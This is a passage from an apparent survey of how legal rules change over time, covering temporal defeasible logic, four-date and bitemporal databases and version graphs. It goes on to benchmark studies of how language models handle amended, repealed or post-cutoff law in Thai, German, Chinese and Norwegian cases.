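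In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, Rotolo (2010) later softened this negative verdict. He found that, under some restrictions, revising the set of rules can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and exceptions. Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues also discuss a model based on belief revision and another based on defeasible logic. One uses points in time and the other uses intervals, and the researchers consider both able to represent complex legal change. The objection therefore applies most strongly to revision methods that don't include dates.

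#### Two timelines

Governatori and Rotolo give the legal system two timelines. The outer timeline contains successive versions of the whole system, which they call repositories. Each repository has an inner timeline that covers the past and future as the law of that day describes them. For example, a retroactive act of 2007 creates a new repository with a different account of 2006 and leaves the 2006 repository unchanged.

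A query now needs two dates. The program uses the first to select the repository, including every rule that has persisted from earlier repositories. It then keeps only the rules in force at the second date, which is on the inner timeline, and checks their conditions. The expression +∂ 10@1 *b* means that *b* has a defeasible proof at time 10 according to repository 1, and −∂ means that it has none.

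The researchers demonstrate the difference between abrogation and annulment on a small set of rules labelled with letters. With some invented legal content, the rules are:

1. A low income makes a person needy.
2. A needy person who applies has a right to a council house.
3. A person with a right to a council house is exempt from a local charge.
4. A disabled person is exempt from the same charge.

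A disabled woman with a low income applies for a house. Under repository 1, she is needy, has a right to the house and is exempt from the charge. The legislature then removes rule 1 with effect from the same date on the inner timeline, which produces repository 2.

| Conclusion about the applicant | Repository 1 | Repository 2 after abrogation | Repository 2 after annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is needy | Yes | Yes | No |
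| She has a right to the house | Yes | Yes | No |
| She is exempt from the charge | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of her disability |

The abrogation column is based on a variant of the logic in which conclusions carry over from one repository to the next. Abrogation gives rule 1 a "void" value, which keeps it in the repository but stops it from producing new conclusions, while annulment gives it an "empty" value, which removes it from the repository. The difference matters because a conclusion can carry over only if its rule still exists in some form.

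Emptying rule 1 removes the applicant's status as a needy person, but by itself it would not remove her right to the house, because rule 2 is still in force and its conditions held when the program first applied it. The annulment procedure therefore marks the status as annulled, then marks every conclusion that depended on it. It stops at any conclusion that has independent support, such as the exemption. In this example, abrogation adds one rule to the system and annulment adds eight.

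A program can generate those eight rules from a formula, but a person still has to make the legal choices. In this variant the applicant remains needy after the abrogation, the same result that caused trouble with medical aid in the earlier example. Someone has to specify that the house remains after the abrogation but the status does not, and the wording of a repealing act may not settle that.

In *Variants of Temporal Defeasible Logics for Modelling Norm Modifications*, Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues had already distinguished changes to a rule that let its conclusions persist from changes that block the conclusions too. The 2008 study supplied the missing technical method for annulment, and *Changing legal systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) is the journal version. The examples show that the logic can express the distinction, but they use only a few rules written for the purpose.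 A real statute with hundreds of cross-references would be a much harder test of the method.

### Four dates for one provision

Database researchers approached the same problem from the side of the text. Fabio Grandi, Federica Mandreoli and Paolo Tiberio proposed storing four times with each provision:

- Publication time is when the official gazette publishes the provision.
- Validity time is the period when the provision is in force.
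- Efficacy time is the period when the provision can apply to actual cases. It can continue after validity has ended, for as long as old cases remain.
- Transaction time, or recording time, is the period when the database holds the entry as its current record.

Governatori and Rotolo use "validity" for the time when a norm enters the legal system and "time of force" for the period when it can produce conclusions.

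LegalRuleML, a standard for writing legal rules in XML, lets programs exchange such dates. Document standards like Akoma Ntoso mark up the text of a law, while LegalRuleML expresses the rules a person has derived from that text, with their strengths and priorities. The person encoding a rule defines points in time and attaches them to the rule, together with a status and a development. For example, they can specify that the rule's status of being in force starts on one date and that its efficacy ends on another. LegalRuleML provides a way to record these dates, but a lawyer still has to work them out.

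Validity time and recording time together are enough to handle a retroactive act. Section 5(2) of the invented Street Markets Act sets a fee of 50 euros from 1 January 2010. On 15 March 2025, the gazette publishes an act that raises the fee to 60 euros with effect from 1 January 2025, and the database's editors record it the same day. The database then contains three entries:

| Fee | Valid time | Recording time |
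|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | [1 January 2010, no end yet) | [1 January 2010, 15 March 2025) |
| 50 euros | [1 January 2010, 1 January 2025) | [15 March 2025, no end yet) |
| 60 euros | [1 January 2025, no end yet) | [15 March 2025, no end yet) |

The fee on 1 February 2025 is given by the entry whose valid time includes that date and whose recording time includes the day of the question. If someone asks on 10 February, only the first entry is on record, so the answer is 50 euros. If someone asks on 10 April, the first entry is no longer current. The second is current but stops being valid on 1 January, so the third applies and the answer is 60 euros.

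Each answer is correct for the day the person asked. A market official who charged 50 euros in February followed the law as anyone could have known it then. If the editors had replaced 50 with 60, a later investigator would see an official who had charged too little for no apparent reason. With both times on record, the investigator can check in April what the database showed in February.

The publication date matters if the editors are slow to record an act. If they don't record it until 20 April, a trader who asks on 10 April will still be told that the fee is 50 euros, although the gazette published the new fee almost four weeks earlier. The recording time shows what the database contained, but only the publication time shows that the database was out of date.

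Efficacy time would matter if the act included a transitional provision, such as one that let traders who already held a licence keep paying 50 euros until that licence expired. The old fee would then have efficacy for them in the summer of 2025, even though its validity had ended.

A table like this does not record why an entry changed. The table would have the same three entries if the fee had been 60 euros since January and an editor had found a typing error in March. The law would not have changed, and the official in February would have relied on a faulty database. To tell the two situations apart, the database needs to record the act behind each change.

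### A graph of versions and the acts behind them

De Martim's model makes that act part of the data. The model is a knowledge graph, a set of entities joined by labelled links. Each provision has a permanent entity for its identity and a separate entity for each dated version. Each change is also an entity. For a change of wording, the three main links lead to the instruction in the amending act, the version the change ended, and the version it created. An insertion only creates a version, and a repeal only ends one.

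A program can derive a version's validity interval, so the graph doesn't need to store it. The interval starts with the event that created the version and ends with the event that terminated it, or stays open if no event has terminated it. This is close to the reasoning of the event calculus, applied to versions of text.

De Martim also uses Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution to test whether a system can answer a question about the past. Did the constitution contain a right to housing in 1999? The graph leads to the answer in these steps:

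1. The constitution's promulgation on 5 October 1988 created the first version of the article's opening clause.
2. Constitutional Amendment 26 ended that version on 14 February 2000 and created a second one, which includes housing.
3. The first version's interval is therefore [5 October 1988, 14 February 2000), and all of 1999 lies within it.
4. The first version does not mention housing, so the answer is no.

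Later amendments added food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a provision on basic income in 2021. A user can also ask what the article said just before the amendment that added transport, without knowing its date. The program finds the amendment event and follows its link to the version it replaced, which lists housing and food but not transport. De Martim points out that a store of dated versions with no record of events can't support this query directly, because nothing in it connects a version to an amendment.

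One amending act often changes many provisions. In the graph, the act's enactment is a large event made up of smaller ones, each with its own links. A user can trace a sentence in the constitution to the exact instruction that inserted it, or list everything an amending act changed.

Existing standards contain some of this information in a less convenient form. LexML, Brazil's standard for legal documents, records each amendment twice, in the amending law's file and in the amended law's file. An event's identifier is unique only within one file, so a program has to match the two records by comparing their source, target, type and date. In de Martim's graph, both laws point to the same event.

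The model also separates the two kinds of time, giving each event a date of publication or recording and an interval of legal effect. The retroactive market fee, for example, would be recorded on 15 March and take effect from 1 January. To reconstruct the law as it appeared in February, a program could ignore all events recorded after February and derive the intervals from the rest. However, de Martim treats publication and recording as one date, whereas Grandi, Mandreoli and Tiberio separate them. A database would need both dates if its editors were slow to record new publications.

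It is somewhat unclear what a version of a law is. *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (De Martim, 2025) classes each dated version as an expression, meaning one wording of a lasting work. In De Martim's paper on the diachronic evolution of norms, each version is a separate work, because an amendment changes the law's force as well as its words. The second approach helps in Canada or the EU, where one version of a law exists in several languages, because all the language texts can belong to the same dated version. But two teams that chose different approaches would have to convert their data before combining it.

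The graph represents only the text and its history. It can show which wording of the damages rule was in force on 10 March, but it doesn't contain the inference that the driver owes money in June. De Martim presents the graph as a foundation on which other systems can reason.

### What each model costs to encode

The models differ mainly in how much a person has to state explicitly. Editors of a snapshot database only have to produce a consolidated text for each date. A timestamped fact, such as "Article 6 lists housing, from 14 February 2000", takes more effort because someone has to isolate the statement and find its dates. Timestamped facts are easy to search, but they reduce an amendment to a statement and a date, whereas de Martim regards an amendment as a relation between an author, a target, a new text, a date and a legal effect.

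The earlier example of a 200-section statute, with 50 amendments of two sections each, produced 300 separately versioned texts. De Martim's graph needs the same texts plus 100 small events grouped under 50 large ones. Each small event has three links, so someone has to identify and check 300 connections.

| Model | What someone has to supply | What a program can then work out |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | A consolidated copy for each date of change | The whole text on a date |
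| Timestamped facts | Separate statements with start and end dates | Whether a statement was true on a date |
| Valid and recording time | Both periods for each entry, with old entries kept | What the record showed on an earlier day |
| De Martim's graph | Each change, linked to its source and to the old and new versions | Which act created or ended a wording |
| Event calculus | The events that begin and end each rule and each effect | Which duties exist on a date |
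| Temporal defeasible logic | Conditions, conclusions, priorities and persistence for every rule | Which effects survive a repeal or an annulment |

The work in the first four rows is mostly reading dates and instructions, and software can do part of it. Brazil has compilations that cover every date on which a law changed, and de Martim suggests extracting versions from them. He proposes using either a language model or a specialised program from the LexML project to divide a law into its articles and paragraphs, and recommends human review in both cases. The last two rows require legal interpretation, because whoever encodes a provision has to decide what it means before writing it as a rule.

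Mistakes in the graph can be hard to see. A version remains in force until an event ends it, so if the software fails to detect a repeal, the graph will keep returning the repealed text as current law. The result will also include the name of the act that created the text, the correct date and a link to the source.

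## How often has the law behind a court decision changed, and what does the wrong version cost a model?

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, audited 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since changed or disappeared. The more often courts rely on such provisions, the more harm a database can do by missing a repeal.

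For every section that a decision cites, the researchers compared the text in force on the day of the decision with the text in force on 1 September 2026. They counted a section as amended if the two texts differ at all, and as repealed if the section or its whole act is gone. They then classified each decision by its most heavily changed citation.

| Court | Decisions | First year | Amended | Repealed | Total changed |
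|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 51,566 | 1935 | 56.1% | 11.0% | 67.1% |
| Constitutional Court | 2,025 | 1998 | 2.7% | 59.8% | 62.4% |
| Administrative Courts | 101,315 | 2001 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 42.6% |
| Court of Appeal for Specialised Cases | 1,744 | 2016 | 19.3% | 3.9% | 23.3% |

The Supreme Court mostly applies old legal codes that the legislature amends piece by piece. The Constitutional Court's high share of repealed law comes from Thailand's new constitutions of 2007 and 2017, which replaced the ones its earlier rulings cite. The specialised appeal court has the lowest figure, but its decisions only go back to 2016. Even among decisions from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years.

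The 50.7% figure overstates how often today's text would mislead someone. A decision that cites ten sections counts as changed if even one of them has changed. Of the cases the researchers later selected for testing models, 71% rely on some changed law, but 65% of the individual citations still match the current text. The audit also counts amendments that only modernise the language. The figure is better read as the share of decisions in which a reader would have to check the old text, not the share that would come out differently today.

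New legislation keeps making existing law out of date. Since 2002 the Thai parliament has passed 1,031 acts, and 55% of them amended or repealed an earlier one. In the 2020s the share was 65%.

### Benchmarks with outdated answers

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. If a reference answer depends on a statute, a later amendment can make it wrong. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked what 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions record about time. In 44, at least some reference answers cite statutes, but only ten give a date for every question and only nine identify the version of the statute. They report that none grades a model on the version.

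This last claim is hard to check because their published table has columns for dates and versions but none for grading. The list also includes the German study by Prior and colleagues and the Chinese study by Huang and colleagues, which both examine whether models apply the law in force on the right date. The gap is clearest in general legal benchmarks, which model developers are more likely to use.

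*NitiBench* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, is already going out of date. Its part on the Civil and Commercial Code has 3,729 questions, and annotators had to approve one another's questions and answers. Two years later, 2.3% of the citations in those questions no longer match the current text of the code. One cites section 1435, on the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality act amended in 2025. The benchmark's 50 tax questions are all still current because the team used only rulings from after 2021 that matched the latest tax code, which also limited the set to 50.

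A model can lose points for knowing the current law if the answer key is outdated. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *PoliLegalLM*, where they tested a Chinese legal model on the LawBench benchmark. In one LawBench task, the model recites an article of a statute, and a program scores how closely the wording matches a reference text. The reference texts date from before September 2023, and some of the articles have changed since. Models with newer training data tend to recite the new wording, which lowers their scores. The team removed questions whose answers had been wrong from the start and added "as of September 2023" to the remaining prompts.

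This repair takes little work. All the answers come from the same period, so one date fits every question and nobody has to work out which articles have changed. However, a model now has to know an older wording and choose it over the current one, so scores on the repaired task aren't comparable with scores that other teams reported on the original. The method also wouldn't work for questions taken from decades of court decisions, because each of those needs its own date.

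### The same section in two versions

The new benchmark by Akarajaradwong and colleagues has 4,071 questions about 1,670 cases that three Thai courts decided between 1949 and 2026. One language model screened the decisions for difficult cases, and another extracted the facts and wrote the questions. The reference answers are passages copied from the decisions, and human annotators checked every case against the original ruling.

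The researchers then tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model received the facts, the questions, the date of the decision and the text of exactly the sections the court had relied on. One run used the text in force on the day of the decision, and the other used the current text. Everything else stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the results should come from the version of the law.

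Three other language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 under the Thai Bar Council's rules for essay examinations, and the median was the final grade. The rules cover both the verdict and the reasoning, and an answer with the wrong verdict can get at most 4 points. The grading models received the court's answer but no information about which version of the law the tested model had received.

In one case, a woman with social insurance died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. A labour court held that the money belonged to the woman's estate and went to her heirs. In 2014 the Supreme Court disagreed, because the Social Security Act listed who could receive the money and siblings were not on the list. An amendment in 2015 added them. When given the text in force in 2014, a model answered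 that the sister had no claim, as the court had held, but when given the current text, it answered that she was first in line to receive the money.

The average results for the 13 models were as follows:

| Law the case relies on | Cases | Points lost with the current text | Verdict matches the court (current text) | Verdict matches the court (text in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | 60.9% | 61.2% |
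| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 53.9% | 58.4% |

The first row is a control group. Both runs used identical text for this group, so the difference of 0.01 shows how little the scores vary by chance.

The losses in the other two rows measure different things. In an amended case, the prompt contains the section's new wording. A repealed section has no current wording, so the prompt leaves it out. The 0.79-point loss therefore measures the effect of missing law. The experiment didn't test how a model performs when given the act that replaced the repealed one.

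Reversals like the one in the sister's case are unusual. On amended law, using the version in force at the time raised the share of correct verdicts by only 1.6 percentage points. Most of the loss was in the reasoning. Among answers with the correct verdict, the average score on amended law was 4.83 with the current text and 5.12 with the text in force at the time; on repealed law, the scores were 3.88 and 4.83. Checking only the verdict would miss most of this loss, but a lawyer who copies the reasoning into a brief could rely on a rule that didn't exist at the time.

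These are modest effects on a 10-point scale. Having the court's sections at all added 0.8 to 2.4 points over answering from memory, depending on the model. Even with the right sections in the right version, no model in this group averaged above 5.8. The models' main weakness was applying the law to the facts.

### Changed rules and changed words

The loss of 0.25 points on amended law is an average over 759 cases. In 428 of them, the amendment changed the rule the question depended on, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331, the amendment changed only the wording, and using the current text did not lower the score.

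A 2014 divorce case illustrates a change in wording. The question was whether a couple had to split two plots of land in half. Section 1533 of the Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman", and since 2025 has divided it equally between the spouses. The answer in this case is the same under both texts.

The example of a changed rule comes from a 1996 bankruptcy case. A court had revoked a transfer of property under section 114 of the Bankruptcy Act, and the question was whether the buyer counted as an interested party who was allowed to pay the debtor's creditors. Section 116 protects people who acquired rights in good faith and for value before the bankruptcy petition. Its 1941 version protected them against "the two preceding sections", sections 114 and 115, but a 1999 amendment replaced those words with "Section 115". The answer changes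 because the new text no longer protects such buyers against section 114.

Since a few words can matter so much, the researchers checked whether the size of an edit predicts its cost. They broke each text into all its sequences of three characters. If *T*(*a*) and *T*(*b*) are the sets of sequences in the old and new texts, the distance between the texts is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*)| / |*T*(*a*) ∪ *T*(*b*)|

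The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no sequences. In the invented Street Markets Act, changing "30 days" to "14 days" cuts a trader's deadline by more than half but replaces only four of the sentence's sequences, which gives a distance of about 0.12.

The Thai results follow the same pattern. The median distance between versions was 0.24. Using the wrong version barely lowered scores when only the wording had changed, whether the edit was above or below the median. When the rule had changed, it lowered scores by 0.21 points for edits below the median and 0.54 points for edits above it. Large edits lowered scores more on average, but a program that flagged only large edits would miss some smaller ones that matter.

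Citations were also a poor indicator of whether a model had read the wrong version of the law. The researchers compared the sections each model cited with those the court relied on, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and superfluous citations. In the cases with a changed rule, using the current text lowered this score by just 0.04. Section 116 has the same number in both versions, so a citation to it looks correct whichever one the model has read. Checking that a cited section exists, a common test for invented citations, doesn't catch this error either.

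The split between rules and wording depends on how each amendment was labelled, and the paper gives two accounts of who did the labelling. The main text and an appendix describe it as manual, while a note beneath the results attributes it to "the judge", the paper's term for the grading models. Lawyers could also disagree about some of the labels, but a few mistakes would not remove the large difference between 0.45 and zero.

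### Why stronger models lose more

The best models in the test lost the most points. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored highest and lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law. Pathumma, a small Thai model, lost nothing on amended law and 0.45 on repealed law.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain this by saying that strong models rely more than weak ones on the text in the prompt, so a wrong text harms their answers more. The scores fit this explanation, since receiving the court's sections raised Muse Glimmer's average by 2.4 points over its answers from memory, but raised Pathumma's by only 1.0.

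Most models lost about a tenth of their score with the wrong version of the law, so the relative loss barely depends on how good the model is. Across all 1,670 cases, using the current text lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 0.57 of its 5.75 points, and that of THaLLE, another small Thai model, by 0.27 of its 2.61 points. The researchers conclude that the loss will grow as models improve, which is true of the number of points lost, but weak models also have fewer points to lose.

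This comparison doesn't include the leading commercial models, which the researchers tested only with the law in force, on 500 of the cases. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, with 7.78 points when it could search the statutes and 7.40 from memory alone. The published results don't show whether a model that remembers so much Thai law would notice that a section in its prompt is too recent for the case or rely on it anyway.

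### Searching the law in force

In practice, models aren't given the right sections, so the researchers also let the 13 models search for them, with no limit on the number of searches. Each search returned the ten sections closest in meaning to the query. One index contained current law. For the other, software filtered the results by the date of the decision, so the models never had to choose a version.

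Searching the law in force at the time instead of current law raised scores by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, roughly half of what the models had lost in the version swap. They didn't recover more because they often failed to find the right sections in either index. They found the court's sections 48% of the time with the dated index and 40% with the current one. The difference matters most in fields where the legislature has replaced the law entirely. In 69 of the 74 narcotics cases, the court relied on at least one provision missing from today's law.

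A dated index helps only if the model searches it. Three of the 13 models practically never searched, so their scores didn't change between the two runs. One of these, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, had received extra training on Thai legal text. Its base model searches about three times per case, so the extra training appears to have made it stop searching.

Muse Glimmer searched almost 16 times per case and gained the most, with 0.32 points on amended law and 1.51 on repealed law. Its gain on repealed law was larger than the 1.35 points it gained from receiving the repealed sections directly, possibly because the index of current law returned newer acts on the same subject, which may have misled the model more than missing text in the prompt did.

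Searching often isn't enough, though. Pathumma searched 2.8 times per case and gained almost nothing on amended law, while Google's Gemma 4 31B searched 3.3 times and gained 0.29 points.

Other teams can check only part of this work. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that a fair benchmark should come with its full collection of dated statutes, since nobody can repeat the experiments without it, but they have not released their own collection of 394,943 dated texts. They have published 498 of the cases with both versions of each section, which is enough to repeat the version swap but not the search experiment.

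### The date of the decision and the date of the events

All these results use the decision date as the reference date. That suits procedural rules, but most other rules apply as they stood on the date of the events, which can be years before a case reaches a supreme court.

The researchers note in an appendix that some decisions cite law that was no longer in force when the court ruled, because courts apply the law from the time of the facts. Sections 2 and 3 of the Thai Penal Code set out this rule for criminal cases. The researchers describe such citations as rare and include them in the repealed group.

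But that identifies only provisions that no longer existed on the day of the ruling. If the legislature amended a section between the events and the decision, the benchmark treats the amended version as correct, because the section still existed on that day. Suppose a German court had decided in November 2017 whether the blood sample of March 2017 was lawful. The benchmark's method would select the version of section 81a that includes the traffic-offence exception, which did not exist in March. If that version were still in force today, the case would go into the unchanged control group, and both runs would give the models the wrong law.

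The paper does not report how many cases have this problem. The audit suggests there could be quite a few, because half of the decisions from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. If statutes changed at a similar rate before those decisions, a cited section would often have been amended when several years passed between the events and the ruling. This is only a rough guess, because many amendments have no bearing on the dispute.

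The error probably leads to an underestimate of how much the wrong version lowers a model's score, because the scores would be expected to differ less when neither run contains the governing text. The error is a more serious problem for ranking models. The reference answer follows the court, which may have applied an older version of the law, while the model has only the later one. A model could then lose points for correctly applying the text it received.

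Adding the date of the events to each case would help, but procedural and substantive rules can follow different dates, so someone would have to assign a reference date to each provision.

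## What do language models answer when the law changed after their training?

In the Thai experiments, researchers put the statutes in the prompt, so they controlled which version each model received. But many people ask a chatbot a legal question without supplying the statute, and it answers from its parameters, which may contain only the old rule.

Prior and colleagues tested how often this leads models to give outdated answers about German law that changed after the models' training cutoff. They also tested for a bias toward newer law, which Huang and colleagues examine in Chinese cases.

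### An objection sent by email

One of the German questions concerns a tenant who receives notice on 10 February 2025. He can't find another home, so on 20 February he emails the landlord to object and explains why moving would be a hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand.

The answer depends on section 574b of the Civil Code. Until the end of 2024, tenants had to object in writing, which meant a document with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, the section has required only text form, which means a legible declaration on a durable medium, such as an email, that names the person making it. The tenant sent his email seven weeks after the new version took effect, so his objection is valid.

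Training data that ends in the autumn of 2024 probably contains the old rule many times. If a model trained on this data applies the rule correctly, it will answer that the tenant's objection is invalid, and it may well cite the right section.

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't necessarily help. *L-MARS* (2025), a paper on a legal search system, gives an example about the US standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised it to $15,750 for single filers under 65 in 2025. Without search, a model chose $15,350 from four options. When asked to show its reasoning, it took the 2024 figure of $14,600, added an estimate for inflation and got $15,350 again. This reasoning was plausible but didn't account for Congress changing the amount. The search system found the current figure on official websites.

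### How the German study worked

Prior and colleagues used a program to find sections with a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, which they treated as the training cutoff, and to pair that version with the one before it. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, checked whether the amendment changed something of substance, such as a right, a deadline or an amount, and then wrote a short case set after the change, with a reference answer. For questions about older law, they reversed the procedure, so the events fell under an earlier version and applying today's text gave the wrong result.

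This produced 697 questions. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer reviewed them and accepted 312. They rejected questions if the amendment was only editorial, both versions led to the same result, the case raised several separate issues, or the reference answer contained a legal error.

Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on an amendment made after the cutoff. Another 113 require an earlier version of a single provision, as in the case of the blood sample from March 2017. The other 84 require several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version. In one of these, an auditor negligently approves faulty accounts in March 2020 and causes a loss of 1.2 million euros. The Commercial Code then capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros. The cap is now 1.5 million, so a model applying today's text would wrongly put the liability at the full 1.2 million.

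ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the post-cutoff questions because their training data ended early enough. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the historical ones. The researchers tested each model in four settings:

- **No tools.** The model answered from its parameters alone.
- **Web search.** The ChatGPT and Claude models decided whether to search and what to search for. DeepSeek had no built-in search, so a script ran a Google search and put the results in its prompt.
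- **Date-filtered retrieval by similarity.** A program read the date in the question and excluded every version that was not valid then. The model named the statute, and the search fetched the passages closest in meaning to the question, along with the full sections they came from.
- **Date-filtered retrieval by table of contents.** The date filter was the same, but the model chose sections from the statute's table of contents.

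Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it relied on and the version of the law it applied. To check these grades, a legal expert independently scored 192 answers to 48 of the questions. Agreement between the expert and the model, measured by kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.75 overall, ranging from 0.55 for the provisions to 0.86 for the outcome.

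### Results on amended law

The table shows how many of the 115 post-cutoff questions received a perfect score on each criterion, and how often the models declined to answer.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, no tools | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by similarity | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
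| ChatGPT-5.1, retrieval by contents | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no tools | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by similarity | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieval by contents | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% without tools is weaker than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and, as Prior and colleagues point out, guessing would get half of those right. The reviewers made the task harder by removing cases in which both versions of the law give the same result. A model that applied the old rule correctly would therefore get every yes-or-no question wrong.

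Some of the correct outcomes must therefore come from mistakes or guesses. For example, a model that wrongly believed section 574b had always allowed emails would decide the tenant's case correctly. Other correct outcomes may reflect knowledge of the change, since an amendment can be public before the training cutoff and take effect after it. The reasoning scores are more informative. Without tools, neither model gave any answer with fully correct reasoning.

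Claude scored lower partly because it refused to answer some cases. It was right in 28 of the 93 cases it answered, or 30%. The prompt told both models to return a fixed sentence if they had too little information, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did. The prompt also told them to rely solely on the legal texts provided, although this setting provided none. The refusals may therefore reflect that instruction as much as any recognition that the law could have changed.

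With web search, ChatGPT-5.1 got only eight more outcomes correct, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 45 more. ChatGPT may have searched less often or found older pages, but the scores alone can't show which. Both forms of date-filtered retrieval did much better, with no statistically significant difference between them. Removing the date filter on a subset of questions substantially reduced accuracy. Even with the filter, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

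### Results on older law

The next table shows the share of historical questions with a fully correct outcome.

| Model | Provisions needed | No tools | Web search | Retrieval by similarity | Retrieval by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
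| DeepSeek v3.2 | One | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Several | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Without tools, these newer models did about as badly on old law as the other two did on new law, although the old versions had been public for years. Web search nearly doubled Claude's score on single provisions but slightly lowered ChatGPT's. DeepSeek reached the right outcome in at most about half of the cases, even when it could retrieve the correct versions.

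Prior and colleagues also split the historical questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of their date range. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent questions. No other setting showed a significant difference. They attribute the gap to search engines favouring current pages, which would lead models to the current version of a statute. That is plausible, but there may also be fewer web pages about the law of 2008. A lower score on older cases doesn't by itself show that a model applied newer law, and the researchers call their evidence for a bias towards current law mixed.

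### What newer tests add

These figures don't show how often chatbots give wrong legal advice in everyday use, because the study contains only questions whose answer depends on the version of the law. Such questions were unusual in the Thai experiment. The cases are also synthetic, and models from the same company wrote and graded them. Every question states its date, so a simple program can find it, but a real client might say only "after my landlord gave me notice", which doesn't give a date.

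The study also included no questions about unchanged law for comparison, so some of the errors could come from the models' general weakness in German law. Retrieving the text of the law helped a great deal, but it would probably help with questions about unamended sections too.

Nicolaysen (2026) made such a comparison with newer models in *norregel*. The 880 questions in his benchmark's main set are about amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on a stated date. The models had no tools. Because the benchmark contains each provision's earlier values, a program can separate outdated answers from other wrong numbers.

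Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model in the test, answered 46.7% of the questions correctly. Another 6.5% of its answers were outdated, and 46.4% (408 answers) were wrong in other ways. Of these 408, 359 were numbers that appear nowhere in the recorded history of the provision. The histories have gaps, so a few of these numbers may be genuine old values. Even so, the model gave outdated values much less often than numbers with no apparent source, like the $15,350 in the tax example.

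Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is June 2026, and only one suitable question concerned a value that took effect later. To test for outdated answers, Nicolaysen ran five models with earlier cutoffs, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and two of Google's Gemma 4 models. Among readable answers, the share of outdated ones was 17.8 percentage points higher for values that took effect after a model's cutoff than for values from before it (95% interval: 7.7 to 28.9).

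Part of this difference may be due to chance. A recent value has more predecessors, so a random wrong number is more likely to match one of them. Questions about values from after the cutoff had about 8 to 10 different earlier values on average, and the others had about 6. Nicolaysen had planned a stricter count, in which an answer is outdated only if it matches the most recent different value. Under that count, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, and he does not regard the effect as robust.

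The stricter count may miss some answers that really are stale, though. If a model's training data contained little text from the last months before its cutoff, the model might give a value that is two or three versions old. Across all the models in this run, only 56% of outdated answers matched the most recent different value. The effect could therefore be anywhere from negligible to large. Other teams can't check the results because the questions are unpublished, and Nicolaysen's company sells evaluations that use them.

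Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the same stated cutoff of August 2025, but they responded very differently to the 36 questions about later values. Opus 4.5 refused or otherwise gave no readable number on 30 of them, while Opus 4.6 did so on only one. Opus 4.6's numbers were outdated far more often for values after the cutoff than for values before it.

### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

Both studies sort their questions by the provider's stated cutoff, but a model's knowledge doesn't stop neatly on that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a stated cutoff of July 2025, yet it gave April 2024 as the end of its knowledge in 69 of its answers to Nicolaysen's questions. Some providers also publish a separate date up to which they consider a model's knowledge reliable. If the questions were sorted by that date instead, 36 suitable questions would fall after the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up from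 nine.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated models' training cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored the answers from 0 to 2, put them in date order and used a statistical method to find where the average score dropped. The dates they detected often differ from those given by the provider or the model.

| Model | Provider's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
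|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

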